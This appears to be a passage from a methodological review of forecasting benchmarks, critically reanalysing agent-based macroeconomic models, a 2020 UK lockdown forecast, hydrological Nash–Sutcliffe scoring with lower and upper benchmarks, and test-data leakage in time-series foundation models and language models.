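An agent-based model simulates many individual households and firms that follow simple rules. Sebastian Poledna, who co-wrote the 2019 input–output study, published the best-known forecasting model of this type in 2023 with Miess, Hommes and Rabitsch. It represents Austria with 8.8 million agents in 64 industries. Its starting state comes from national accounts, input–output tables, census data and business statistics, so GDP and the size of each industry match the actual figures for the starting quarter.

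In each simulated quarter, firms forecast demand, set production targets, hire workers, borrow and buy inputs. Households earn and spend, and the central bank sets an interest rate. GDP is the sum of everyone's output. Buyers and sellers meet partly at random, so every run is different, and the forecast is the average of 500 runs.

The agents form their expectations with AR(1) rules, and in the basic version government spending and foreign trade also follow AR(1) processes. The model therefore contains the same kind of forecast as the benchmark. Comparing it with an autoregression tests whether the firms, markets and balance sheets built around those rules improve the forecast.

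*BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025), which Poledna co-wrote, describes the 2023 model's short-term forecasts as "competitive with" those of VAR and DSGE models. That was an achievement for agent-based models, which economists had mostly used to reproduce general patterns such as the distribution of firm sizes. But given Edge and Gürkaynak's finding, matching a DSGE model is a modest standard of accuracy.

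The study reports both unconditional forecasts and conditional ones, which use the actual future values of some inputs, as Meese and Rogoff's exchange-rate models did. The difference is large for a small trading country. GDP is consumption plus investment plus government spending plus exports minus imports. Suppose GDP is 100, exports fall from 50 to 45, and imports fall from 45 to 42. A forecaster given those figures already knows that trade will take 2 points off GDP. If government spending is given too, only consumption and investment are left to predict. A fair benchmark would be an autoregression with the same future values as extra predictors.

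Conditional and unconditional forecasts are easy to confuse in later work. Jaraiz plots the Austrian model's conditional forecasts for 2011–2019 alongside the IMF's, with average errors of 0.51 points for the model and 0.79 for the IMF. The IMF had to forecast exports, so the model's smaller error does not show that it would have beaten the IMF with the same information.

### The Austrian model in 38 countries

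In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) ran the Austrian model for all 38 OECD countries. They also built their own version, which adds a housing market, several banks and more varied households. They forecast five aggregates up to three years ahead from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017, and compared both models with an AR(1) fitted to log changes.

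The table shows how much lower each model's error was than the AR(1)'s. Negative values mean that the model did worse.

| Aggregate | Austrian model, 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years | New model, 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −3% | −9% | −10% | 41% | 43% | 62% |
| Inflation | −2% | 2% | 2% | 44% | 50% | 63% |
| Household consumption | −12% | −19% | −22% | 60% | 38% | 44% |
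| Government consumption | 1% | −1% | 0% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Investment | 30% | 28% | 31% | 62% | 57% | 58% |

Across five aggregates and six horizons, the Austrian model's forecasts were worse than the AR(1)'s in 16 of 30 comparisons, equal in four and better in ten. They were worse for GDP at every horizon, and six of the ten better results were for investment. Even these were better only relative to the AR(1). In an example for Austria from 2015 to 2018, Wiese and colleagues write that all the models failed to predict investment well.

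The new model performed best in all 30 cells. One reason to take this seriously is that Wiese and colleagues estimated its parameters without data from the test period. They simulated the model with a million parameter sets, trained a neural network to infer the parameters from the simulated growth rates, and then gave the network the actual averages for 1990 to early 2013. The AR(1) could use more recent data, up to the start of each forecast, at least in the Austrian example.

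The size of the wins is harder to accept. If the AR(1)'s score is that of an ordinary forecast, a 62 per cent lower RMSE means an MSE about 86 per cent lower. D'Agostino and colleagues found that the Federal Reserve staff's MSE for American output one year ahead was only 11 per cent below a naive forecast's after 1985. The errors in the study hardly grow beyond the first few quarters, which suggests that they refer to quarterly growth rates. No one is known to have predicted most of the variation in quarterly growth up to three years ahead.

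The scoring method may explain much of the gap. Wiese and colleagues calculated the RMSE of each of 1,000 simulated paths and took the median, instead of averaging the paths first and scoring the average. They describe the AR(1)'s error as a median over 1,000 trajectories too, which suggests that they also simulated the AR(1) with random shocks. A random path is a poor forecast, because its own noise is added to the economy's. If actual surprises have a standard deviation of $s$ and the simulated shocks have one of $rs$, then, ignoring persistence, the typical error is

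$$\text{RMSE of one path}=s\sqrt{1+r^2}$$

The AR(1)'s ordinary forecast, without added shocks, has an RMSE of only $s$. This is lower than the RMSE with shocks by 29 per cent if $r=1$ and 55 per cent if $r=2$. A value of 2 is conceivable, because the AR(1)'s fitting period included the crash of 2008–09 while most of the test period was calm. A model that only forecast average growth with little noise could then appear to beat the AR(1) by about as much as the new model did. Scoring every model's average path would settle whether this explains the new model's advantage. The paper's current scoring also disadvantages the Austrian model, whose inventors averaged 500 runs, so its 16 losses do not come from an exact replication of the 2023 test.

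According to the paper, the AR(1) in the Austrian example was fitted to nominal GDP, which includes price rises, but the chart shows real GDP. If the text is correct, the benchmark's growth forecasts were too high by roughly the rate of inflation.

The abstract reports a "highly statistically significant margin" over both rivals, but the main formal comparison is only with the Austrian model. It uses Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the observed data are under one model than under the other. About 65 per cent of the 760 Bayes factors, one for each country and starting quarter, favoured the new model. Most of the forecast windows overlap, because the years from 2013 to 2020 contain fewer than three separate three-year windows, and many of the countries share a business cycle. The 760 factors are therefore much weaker evidence than 760 independent tests would be. The new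 model also had lower errors than the Austrian one for every aggregate in 33 of the 38 countries, but these countries are not independent tests either.

Wiese and colleagues chose to calibrate seven parameters because these seemed to improve forecasts most. They do not specify whether those forecasts included the test years. If so, they chose the model partly using the data on which they tested it.

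### The Canadian model's pricing rules

The Bank of Canada developed CANVAS, a variant of the Austrian model. Hommes, Poledna and three co-authors described it in a 2022 working paper and a 2025 journal article, and Wiese and colleagues cite it among agent-based models whose forecasts have matched or beaten those of standard models. In CANVAS, each firm adjusts its growth forecast and prices to the demand and costs it faces.

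Wiese and colleagues included these mechanisms in their model with three switches and tried all eight combinations. The best forecasts of GDP growth for the years before the test came with all three switched off, in every one of the 38 countries, Canada included. With the switches off, a firm expects its demand to grow at the rate forecast for its whole sector. It raises its price in line with a common forecast of producer-price inflation:

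$$P_f(t)=\left(1+\bar\pi(t)\right)P_f(t-1)$$

Here $\bar\pi(t)$ is the inflation forecast that all firms share, based on past data. The Canadian mechanisms did not improve these forecasts, though they may still be useful for studying policy. The study also lacks a benchmark that uses the shared forecast alone. If that forecast predicts inflation as well as the full simulation does, the simulated firms add nothing to the accuracy.

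### A map of wins and losses in the European Union

Meligrana and colleagues rewrote the Austrian model as open-source software and added a procedure for testing it in many countries. They demonstrate the procedure on a variant in which the agents' AR(1) rules apply to growth rates instead of levels. They start a forecast in every quarter from 2010 to 2019, and a map shows, for each country and variable, the autoregression's RMSE minus the agent-based model's at a horizon of four quarters. Stars mark the differences that are significant in a Diebold–Mariano test.

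The agent-based model did notably better for investment in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but the autoregression tended to do better for GDP and inflation in many. The article's text doesn't count wins, losses or stars, but the pattern agrees with the 38-country study, where the Austrian model also did well on investment and badly on GDP. The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone because the two teams wrote their programs separately and scored them differently.

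A few stars would not mean much. If the map covered all 27 EU members and five variables, it would have 135 cells, and about 13 of them would get stars by chance at the 10 per cent level. One of the variables is Euribor, an interest rate that is the same across the euro area, so the Euribor cells for euro-area countries repeat a single comparison.

The choice of dates also matters. Four-quarter forecasts that start in 2019 end in 2020, and in the second quarter of that year Austria's GDP was about 14 per cent below its pre-pandemic trend. One miss of 14 points adds as much to the sum of squared errors as 87 misses of 1.5 points. If those quarters are in the test, the RMSE comparison for a country may depend mostly on which model happened to forecast lower GDP before the pandemic. Half of the starting quarters also fall before 2015, when, according to the article, the calibration is more prone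 to fail because data are missing.

In 2026, Hommes and Poledna published an agent-based forecasting study of the Great Recession, the sovereign debt crisis and the pandemic in the euro area. All three crises were over by then, so the modellers knew what their model had to reproduce.

### Forecasting growth from one input–output table

Jaraiz asks how much of this detail a forecaster needs. His simulator has about 2,000 workers and uses a single input–output table with 64 industries, the size of the workforce and a normal unemployment rate. Workers start firms where they see unmet demand, and firms close when their wealth turns negative. Once the simulated economy settles into the pattern of one year's table, it runs freely for 12 months. The trend in its GDP over those months is the growth forecast for the following year.

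For Austria, Jaraiz made nine yearly forecasts, for 2011 to 2019, each usually an average of 12 runs. The average absolute error was 1.22 points. He emphasizes the error of 0.42 points for the five years he classes as normal, which leave out 2012–2015 because of the euro crisis and its aftermath. He compares this with 0.54 for seven forecasting institutions. His benchmarks include a constant forecast of 2 per cent growth but no autoregression. He scores the constant forecast only on the five normal years, when it missed by 0.54 points.

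Applying that constant to every year in the paper's four country panels gives a different picture.

| Country | Model, years Jaraiz emphasizes | Model, all nine years | Always 2%, all nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0.42 (five years) | 1.22 | 0.95 |
| Sweden | 0.80 (seven years) | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Germany | 3.68 (all nine) | 3.68 | 0.95 |
| France | 2.76 (seven years) | 4.47 | 0.78 |

The constant forecasts better than the model in all four countries. In Sweden it does so even over the seven years that Jaraiz classes as normal, with an error of 0.73 against the model's 0.80. The two years excluded for France are those of the model's largest errors, when it forecast growth of 11.7 per cent and then a fall of 9.9 per cent. Jaraiz calls these forecasts outliers that may come from faults in the tables, but a forecaster using the model at the time would have published them.

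*Input-Output Tables as Sufficient Statistics for Short-Run GDP Forecasting* (Jaraiz and Pinacho, 2026) gives year-by-year figures for Austria. The model's forecasts range from 2.0 to 3.2 per cent, while actual growth ranged from 0 to 3.1 per cent. The correlation between forecast and actual growth is −0.42, so the model tended to forecast higher growth for the years that turned out worse. Replacing every forecast with their average, 2.57 per cent, would have lowered the error from 1.22 to 1.18 percentage points. Over 2012–2019, a benchmark that repeated the previous year's growth would have had an error of 0.86 points, compared with 1.29 for the model.

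In the five normal years the model beat its own average, with an error of 0.42 points against 0.49. But each forecast is an average of 12 random runs and has a standard error of 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the advantage could easily be noise. Jaraiz acknowledges that five observations are too few for a significance test.

He defends the split by saying that he classified the years by documented events, not by the model's errors, and that institutions also failed in the crisis, but they failed much less. Against the Eurostat series, the IMF's average error was 0.81 points in the four crisis years and 0.78 in the normal ones, while the model's was 2.22 and 0.42. The split also reduces a nine-year test to the years that were easy to forecast, because growth in them was close to what a healthy economy usually achieves, and nobody knew at the end of 2011 which group 2012 would belong to.

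Scoring forecasts separately on normal years can handicap a constant fitted to the full sample, as one of Jaraiz's benchmarks shows. He takes Austria's average growth over all nine years, 1.52 per cent, and scores it on the five normal years. Its error there is 0.83 percentage points, larger than that of the 2 per cent guess, because the excluded crisis years pulled the average down. Over all nine years, its error is 0.89 points, smaller than that of either the guess or the model.

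The forecasts also relied on later data more than the March paper suggests. Jaraiz and Pinacho disclose that every yearly run used a measure of how much Austrian households spent out of their wealth in 2019, the last year of the test. They add that using each year's own figure removes the errors, but they do not publish those forecasts. If changing one number can remove errors of 2 points or more, that number needs as much scrutiny as a fitted parameter. Official input–output tables also appear years late, so nobody could have used the 2010 table to forecast 2011.

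Over all nine years, Jaraiz's small simulator had an error of 1.22 points and Poledna's large one had an error of 0.51, though Poledna's forecasts were given actual future inputs. These errors are too far apart to support Jaraiz's argument that the two simulators reach similar accuracy because both use an input–output table, and that the table therefore matters more than the agents' behaviour. Their errors are closer in the normal years, but a constant forecast, which uses no table, also comes close in those years.

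### A forecast issued before the outcome

*In and out of lockdown* reports a forecast from an input–output model of the British economy, released on 21 May 2020 during Britain's first pandemic lockdown. The model predicted that second-quarter GDP would be 21.5 per cent below its level at the end of 2019. The official estimate after the quarter ended was a fall of 22.1 per cent.

| Forecast from May 2020 | Fall in GDP | Error, in points |
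|---|---|---|
| Median of institutions and financial firms | 16.6% | 5.5 too small |
| Input–output model | 21.5% | 0.6 too small |
| Bank of England | about 30% | about 8 too large |

An autoregression would have been a pointless benchmark here. Fitted to earlier data, it would have forecast a fairly normal quarter and missed by more than 20 points, because it contained no information about the lockdown. The other forecasts are a much better comparison, since those forecasters also knew about the lockdown. More than half the quarter had passed by 21 May, but the official figure for it did not yet exist.

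The model works in daily steps. A lockdown reduces the number of people who can work in each industry, and households change what they buy. Firms with too few workers or customers produce less and order less from their suppliers. Firms that run out of essential inputs have to cut production even if they have enough workers and customers.

The results depend heavily on which inputs the model treats as essential. A Leontief model assumes that every industry needs all its inputs in fixed proportions, so steelmaking would stop if restaurants closed, because steel firms buy canteen meals. The team asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could do without for two months, and let production in the model continue without those inputs.

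After the outcome was known, the team compared 30 scenarios, which combined six assumptions about who could work with five about essential inputs. Most gave output between April and June that was too high or too low by up to about 10 points. Two that combined severe restrictions with the Leontief rule overstated the fall by about 30 points. The team did not search for the best-fitting parameters, because with only one pandemic to fit, the parameters would have reflected its peculiarities.

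The original forecast remained among the best for total output, though some alternatives did slightly better for individual industries. The choice of who could work usually mattered more than the choice of essential inputs. Surprisingly, the scenario that followed Britain's actual rules did badly. Those rules closed only a few industries by law, and the scenario understated the fall by 8 to 12 points with every treatment of inputs except the Leontief rule. The successful forecast used a list of essential industries based on Italy's stricter rules. The team argues that this list described British firms' behaviour better because many of them, such as car makers, closed without being ordered to.

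This was partly luck, since the team did not choose the Italian list to predict voluntary closures. Errors in different industries also cancelled out. In the scenario the team later preferred, car production fell to about 63 per cent of its earlier level, but it actually fell to little more than 20 per cent. Air transport fell to about 50 per cent in the model and 3 per cent in reality. The model did get some less obvious cases right. Public administration and a group of scientific and technical services both faced almost no direct restrictions, but only the scientific and technical services lost much output, because their business customers cut orders.

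Because the forecast was issued in May, nobody could fit a parameter to the outcome, pick the best of the 30 scenarios after seeing it, or drop an inconvenient quarter. Later simulations by Jaraiz and Pinacho show how much room there is for such choices once the outcome is known. The simulations reproduce Austria's fall in the second quarter of 2020 almost exactly, at 13.95 per cent against an actual 14.22. Jaraiz and Pinacho report that a different measure of industries' activity would have made the simulated fall 5 to 7 percentage points too small. They also disclose that an earlier version adjusted the restrictions for the following winter towards the actual path of GDP, a step they later removed. For Britain, with the same spending parameter as for Austria, their model produced a fall of 17.5 per cent against an actual 22.4 on their measure.

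A forecast made early could still be accurate by luck. A forecaster who picked a number at random between the other two forecasts in the table would have had about a 9 per cent chance of landing within 0.6 points of the outcome. The forecast may also be remembered only because it was accurate, since one that missed by 10 points would have attracted less attention. To distinguish skill from luck, the team would have to issue forecasts for many quarters with the same procedure and publish all of them.

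## River flow: scoring a model between a lower and an upper benchmark

Hydrologists' standard score compares a model of river flow with the average flow over the test period, which nobody could have known beforehand. Most models still beat this benchmark easily, so some hydrologists now use two others: a lower one that any useful model should beat, and an upper one that indicates what a good model can achieve.

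The models in this section mostly simulate flow instead of forecasting it. They calculate how much water reaches the river from each day's actual rainfall and temperature, much as Meese and Rogoff's exchange-rate models used actual interest rates.

### The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency

The score comes from Nash and Sutcliffe (1970), in *River Flow Forecasting Through Conceptual Models*, and hydrologists call it the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

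$$\text{NSE}=1-\frac{\sum_t(q_t-\hat q_t)^2}{\sum_t(q_t-\bar q)^2}$$

Here $q_t$ is the observed flow, $\hat q_t$ the model's flow and $\bar q$ the mean of the observed flows over the evaluation period. A perfect model scores 1, a model as accurate as the mean scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. The out-of-sample R² of stock returns has the same formula, except that it uses a mean known at the forecast origin.

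Suppose the flows on three days are 4, 6 and 8, and a model gives 5, 6 and 6. Its squared errors add up to 5.

| Benchmark | Sum of squared errors | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the evaluation period, 6 | 8 | 0.375 |
| Mean of an earlier period, 3 | 35 | 0.857 |

The evaluation-period mean is the least-squares constant for those days, so a model's NSE is never higher than its score against an earlier mean.

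The handicap is usually much smaller than in this example. If daily flow has a standard deviation of 2 and the earlier mean is off by 0.5, the earlier mean has an MSE of 4 + 0.5² = 4.25, while the evaluation-period mean has an MSE of 4. A model with an MSE of 1.2 then scores 0.72 against the earlier mean and 0.70 against the evaluation-period mean. The difference becomes important when a dry decade follows a wet one.

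Nash and Sutcliffe proposed the efficiency score as a guide to building models. The modeller starts with a simple model, optimizes its parameters, calculates its efficiency, and adds a part only if the efficiency rises enough. If the modeller does all this on one record, both the model and the mean are fitted to the data being scored. The mean has a one-sided advantage only when the modeller tests the model on years that were not used to fit it.

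### High scores on seasonal rivers

Suppose a river's flow averages 2 in the winter half of the year and 10 in the summer half, with random variation of standard deviation 1 around each average. The variance around the yearly mean of 6 is 16 + 1, or 17. A model that always predicts the season's average has an MSE of 1 and an NSE of 0.94, although it cannot predict individual floods. On a river that averages 6 all year with the same random variation, a model with the same MSE has an NSE of 0.

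Schaefli and Gupta (2007), in *Do Nash values have value?*, show this effect for three Swiss mountain rivers. They compared a hydrological model with the mean flow for each calendar day. The last column of the table gives the reduction in squared error that the two scores imply.

| River | NSE of the model | NSE of the calendar-day mean | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhone | 0.94 | 0.83 | 65% |
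| Lonza | 0.92 | 0.72 | 71% |
| Drance | 0.90 | 0.84 | 38% |

The three models have almost the same NSE, but the one for the Drance improves much less on what can be predicted from the calendar alone. The published reductions are 55, 62 and 22 per cent. Rounding cannot explain why they are lower, but they rank the rivers in the same order.

A calendar-day benchmark can also benefit from including the test years in its averages. With ten years of data, each day's value is an average of ten flows. By the simple error formulas, its MSE would be about 10 per cent below the true year-to-year variance when scored on those ten years, and about 10 per cent above it when scored on new years.

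Much of a model's apparent skill also comes from the rainfall it receives, because rivers rise after rain. Schaefli and Gupta therefore built a benchmark from rainfall alone, scaling it to match the average flow, smoothing it over several days and delaying it by a day or two. In three tests, hydrological models all had an NSE of 0.87, but their squared error was lower than the rainfall benchmark's by 72 per cent for the Leaf River in Mississippi in 1948, 56 per cent for the same river in 1978 and 85 per cent for the Rietholzbach in Switzerland.

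According to *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026), hydrologists have known about these problems for decades, but formal use of any benchmark other than the long-term mean is still relatively uncommon.

### A floor and a ceiling

In *How good is good in hydrological modelling?*, Seibert, Vis and colleagues (2018) objected to the habit of calling a model good because its NSE exceeds a fixed value such as 0.7. They proposed judging the model against benchmarks for what "could and should be expected" in each catchment, the area that drains into the river at the measuring point.

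Both benchmarks come from a simple hydrological model. For the lower one, the researcher runs it many times with random parameters and averages the simulated flows. These runs use the catchment's weather but have learned nothing from its river. For the upper one, the researcher calibrates the same model, which means adjusting its parameters until the simulated flow matches the observed flow as closely as possible. Scaling a model's score linearly between the two gives

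$$S=\frac{\text{NSE}_{\text{model}}-\text{NSE}_{\text{lower}}}{\text{NSE}_{\text{upper}}-\text{NSE}_{\text{lower}}}$$

With a lower benchmark of 0.47, an upper benchmark of 0.75 and a model at 0.68, the scaled score is 0.21/0.28, or 0.75. The model achieves three quarters of the improvement that calibration brings to the simple model.

If all three are scored on the same days, they share the same denominator in the NSE, which cancels:

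$$S=\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{lower}}-\text{MSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{lower}}-\text{MSE}_{\text{upper}}}$$

The evaluation-period mean therefore does not affect the scaled score. Any advantage from later data now depends on how the researcher calibrated the upper benchmark.

### Which years the calibration uses

The calibration years have differed between studies. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2019) used benchmark runs from the 2018 work for 447 American catchments. These were calibrated on October 1999 to September 2008 and scored on October 1989 to September 1999. The upper benchmark was therefore out-of-sample, but it used later years to reconstruct earlier ones, which no forecaster could do.

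The table shows the median NSE of several models and the scaled score calculated from those medians. Scaling each catchment separately could give somewhat different scores.

| Model | Median NSE | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|
| VIC, one calibration for the whole country | 0.307 | −0.42 |
| Lower benchmark, 1,000 random parameter sets | 0.416 | 0 |
| SAC-SMA, calibrated for each catchment | 0.603 | 0.72 |
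| Upper benchmark, 100 calibrated parameter sets | 0.676 | 1 |
| Neural network, average of eight runs | 0.758 | 1.32 |

VIC and SAC-SMA are established hydrological models. Judged by NSE alone, VIC beats the mean flow in the typical catchment, so it seems to have some skill. But a different model with random parameters did better, so VIC's national calibration was less useful than it appeared.

The neural network, by contrast, scored above the upper benchmark, which is only the best result of one type of model and not a limit on what is predictable. Kratzert and colleagues trained the network on 531 catchments together, so it could apply what it learned from one river to another, whereas the upper benchmark was calibrated to each river separately. Averaging eight runs helped a little, but the median for single runs was still 0.731, a scaled score of 1.21.

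*Setting the Bar* (Seibert, Vis and Pool, 2026) calibrates its upper benchmark on the same years used for scoring. The first one or two years let the model's simulated snow, soil water and groundwater settle, and all the remaining years are used for both calibration and scoring. The upper benchmark is therefore a full-sample benchmark, like the ARIMA models fitted to every year in the 2019 input–output study.

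Both referees questioned this in the public discussion of *Setting the Bar*. Benedikt Heudorfer wrote that machine-learning researchers would consider it data leakage. Tam Nguyen pointed out that the benchmark could be lower in another period, and that a more complex model might fit its calibration years so well that the ceiling became unrealistic.

The upper benchmark has only 13 adjustable parameters, compared with thousands of daily flows. But successive days are not independent, and a handful of floods can account for much of the squared error, so the simple error formulas probably understate how much the benchmark gains from being scored on the years used to calibrate it. Suppose it scores 0.75 on those years but would score 0.70 on new ones, and the lower benchmark scores 0.47 on both. A model that scores 0.68 on new years then has a scaled score of 0.75 if the upper benchmark is set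 at the published 0.75, and 0.91 if it is set at 0.70. As with any benchmark fitted to the full sample, beating this one is stronger evidence than falling short of it.

The lower benchmark does not have this problem, because its parameters are random. A researcher can make the upper benchmark out-of-sample too by calibrating it on the same years as the model under test and scoring all three on the same later years.

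### Benchmarks for more than 6,000 catchments

Seibert and colleagues calculated both benchmarks for over 6,000 catchments from 13 data sets, covering Australia, Brazil, Chile, the United States and much of Europe. They ran HBV, a widely used model that treats a catchment as a series of connected stores of snow, soil water and groundwater. The lower benchmark is the average flow from 1,000 runs with random parameters. For the upper benchmark, they calibrated the model ten times with a search algorithm, using 3,500 runs each time, and kept the best score.

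| NSE | Lowest tenth of catchments, at most | Median | Highest tenth, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower benchmark | −1.31 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Upper benchmark | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

A fixed threshold of 0.7 would therefore pass an uncalibrated model in more than a tenth of catchments and fail a calibrated one in many others. Both benchmarks tended to be higher in wet catchments, where rainfall largely determines the flow, than in dry ones, where evaporation matters more. In the United States, the lower benchmark was close to the upper one near the east and west coasts but far below it in the centre.

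The study recommends using both benchmarks routinely. For the lower one, it advises using at least 1,000 random parameter sets, because the result then hardly depends on which sets are drawn. Researchers should also report the ranges from which they drew the parameters, since large changes to them can affect the score considerably. Parameters calibrated on other catchments in the region generally make a harder lower benchmark, but not where random parameters already do badly.

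Another recommendation is to score the average of the simulated flows instead of taking the median score of the individual runs. The average flow had the higher NSE in 99 per cent of catchments, because errors in different runs partly cancel. Nguyen objected that the average may not correspond to any possible set of parameters, but Seibert and colleagues prefer it because it preserves the total amount of water. The average is also more useful as a lower benchmark, since it is stronger and takes no more computation.

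### What the second benchmark adds

Vis, Lewis and van Meerveld (2018) point out in *The goodness-of-fit myth in hydrological modelling* that an NSE of 0.8 can indicate either a good or a poor simulation. These two invented catchments show why we need both benchmarks to tell which it is.

| Catchment | Lower | Upper | Model | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet mountains | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
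| Dry plain | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

By NSE alone, the model seems better in the mountains. Compared only with the upper benchmark, it does equally well in both places, falling short by 0.06. The lower benchmark shows that most of the score in the mountains required no knowledge of the river, but judging the model's gain over that benchmark also requires the upper one. The gain of 0.04 in the mountains is disappointing because calibration could have gained 0.10. If the upper benchmark were 0.81, the same gain would be 80 per cent of what calibration could achieve.

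### When the scaled score misleads

If the benchmarks are almost equal, small differences produce extreme scores. With a lower benchmark of 0.84 and an upper one of 0.86, a model at 0.80 has a scaled score of −2 and one at 0.88 has a score of 2. A few catchments like this can dominate an average. Seibert and colleagues advise checking whether both benchmarks are high, in which case almost any model would do well, or both are low, in which case HBV may be unsuitable or the data may be faulty.

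A poor upper benchmark can also make a poor model look excellent. Suppose a dam controls a river's flow and HBV does not represent the dam. The lower benchmark has an NSE of 0.05, the upper one 0.25 and a new model 0.30. The new model's scaled score is 1.25, yet its squared error is still 70 per cent of what always predicting the mean flow would give. The original NSE is needed to show that none of these models works well.

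A score above 1 may mean that a model represents the catchment better than HBV does, or only that it has more parameters to fit to the calibration years. Kratzert and colleagues' result favours the first explanation for their neural network, because they scored it on years that were not used to fit either the network or the upper benchmark.

Researchers can reduce the dependence on one model by using several simple benchmarks. In *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty*, Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2026) compared the US National Water Model with 17 benchmarks in about 4,900 river basins. The benchmarks included average flows, scaled rainfall and models with one or two parameters. They fitted the benchmarks to the period used to calibrate the national model, October 2016 to September 2021, and scored everything on the other years from 1980 to 2022, so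 neither the national model nor the benchmarks had the advantage of being fitted to the test years.

They used a different score, which combines correlation, bias and variability, and resampled whole years to see how much the score depended on the period. Comparison with the simple benchmarks showed considerable limits to the national model's performance in about a third of the basins used to calibrate it and about half of those where its parameters came from elsewhere. In most basins, the choice of years did not change whether the model or the benchmark did better. The test used daily averages, but forecasters mainly use the model for hourly flood predictions and correct it with recent observations.

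The basins where a benchmark outperformed the national model only partly overlapped with those where the model had low scores. Some of the model's apparently good results were in basins where a much simpler method would have done better.

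## Pretrained forecasting models that may have seen the answers

The neural network that outperformed the calibrated river models had learned from 531 catchments at once. Developers of time-series foundation models go much further, training on thousands or millions of series from unrelated fields, such as electricity use, web traffic and retail sales. Users then apply these models to a new series without refitting. Kratzert and colleagues knew which years were in their network's training data, but users of a foundation model often don't, so the candidate may have learned from the test period when the simple benchmark has not. This is the reverse of the 2019 input–output study, in which the benchmark had learned from the test period.

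### Parameters that can store outcomes

During pretraining, a forecasting model predicts the later part of many short stretches of data from the earlier part, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the errors. To forecast a new series, the user supplies its recent values, and the parameters stay fixed. Given steel output for 2001–2006, the model should forecast 2007 from patterns it learned in other series. But if its training data included the steel series up to 2010, the six values supplied may be enough for it to reproduce the 2007 figure from that data.

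An autoregression with two parameters cannot memorize the ten years of data it is fitted to. Foundation models have far more parameters. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) reports that the largest version of Amazon's Chronos has 710 million parameters and was trained on about 84,000 series, which is more than 8,000 parameters per series. Google's TimesFM has 200 million parameters and was trained on about 100 billion observations, or 500 per parameter, so it cannot memorize them all. It could still memorize some, especially from series that appear several times in its training data.

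A model that has memorised test outcomes can appear better at forecasting than it is. If it has memorised a fifth of them and forecasts the rest only as well as the benchmark, its MSE will be about 20 per cent lower than the benchmark's. For an autoregression, we can use the number of parameters and observations to estimate roughly how much fitting to the whole sample lowers the MSE. We have no such formula for a foundation model, because nobody knows which outcomes it has memorised.

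### The test series in the training data

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 published models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6 per cent had never appeared in any model's training or fine-tuning data. Teams often test their models on datasets that other teams used for training. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was used as an unseen test for Chronos and TimesFM. Copies under other names make overlaps hard to spot. The dataset "Elecdemand" is part of the same Australian data with its values divided by 1,000.

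Meyer and colleagues also summarize an experiment by the GIFT-Eval developers, who maintain a collection of test datasets. They compared an existing version of the model Moirai, whose training data included some of the test datasets, with a version they trained on data that didn't overlap with them. The existing version's average percentage error was lower by 4 points for the small model, 13 for the medium one and 34 for the large one. This fits the idea that larger models store more of their training data.

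However, the leak may not explain the whole pattern. From the small model to the large one, the leaked version's error fell from 90 to 70 per cent, while the clean version's rose from 94 to 104 per cent. A third of the increase in the gap comes from the clean version getting worse. The two versions' training data also differed in more than the leak. The published table gives six identical pairs of results for two datasets, probably because of a copying error, but leaving out the repeats changes the three gaps only slightly, to 5, 14 and 32 points.

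A smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast without having seen it, so a very low error does not prove a leak. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tune a model briefly on the suspect dataset and treat fast improvement with little change in the parameters as a sign of earlier exposure. Across six models, their best detector had a balanced accuracy of 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. It also classed 97 per cent of cases in a newer, presumably clean benchmark as clean, but they had set its threshold to avoid false positives, so it would miss many real leaks.

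### Related series from the same dates

A model can learn about the test period from related series, even if it is never trained on the test series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which two models forecast metro ridership in Madrid in 2024. Both were trained on data for buses, roads and trains, but not the metro. The model whose training data stopped before the test period had an average absolute error of 439. The model whose data continued through the test period had an error of 248, which is 43 per cent lower. The more recent data may also have helped the second model in ordinary ways, apart from providing information about the test period.

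In their own experiment, Meyer and colleagues trained small neural networks on 484 series, of which seven were stock indices from outside the S&P 500, and then had them forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. In one version the seven indices stopped at the end of 2019. In the other they continued through the pandemic crash, which leaked information about the forecast period. Up to 1 May, the average error was 217 points without the leak and 190 with it. After that date the two versions were equally accurate.

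The leaked version did better in eight of ten training runs, and a paired *t* test on the published results gives a statistic of 2.6, above the threshold of 2.26. But all ten runs forecast the same crash, just as the 43 countries in the 2019 study shared the same crisis. The test therefore shows only that the result does not depend on the random start of training, and we cannot infer from it how large the leak would be in another crisis or in a foundation model trained on millions of series.

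### Language models that have read about the outcome

A language model can learn an inflation rate from a news report even if its training data don't include the series. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models recalled exact economic and financial values from before their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data end. They argue that a test on the years before the cutoff cannot separate skill from memory, because either could produce the same forecast.

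In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this recall with 2,226 dated American facts, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. The models chose from three or four answers. For the numerical facts, the team counted only months in which repeating the previous month's value would give the wrong answer. Guessing would be right about 27 per cent of the time.

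GPT-5, a model from 2025, answered 76 per cent of questions correctly but labelled the answer as known in only 38 per cent of cases. When it labelled the answer as unknown, it was still right 61 per cent of the time. Removing every outcome labelled as known would therefore leave much of the leak in place.

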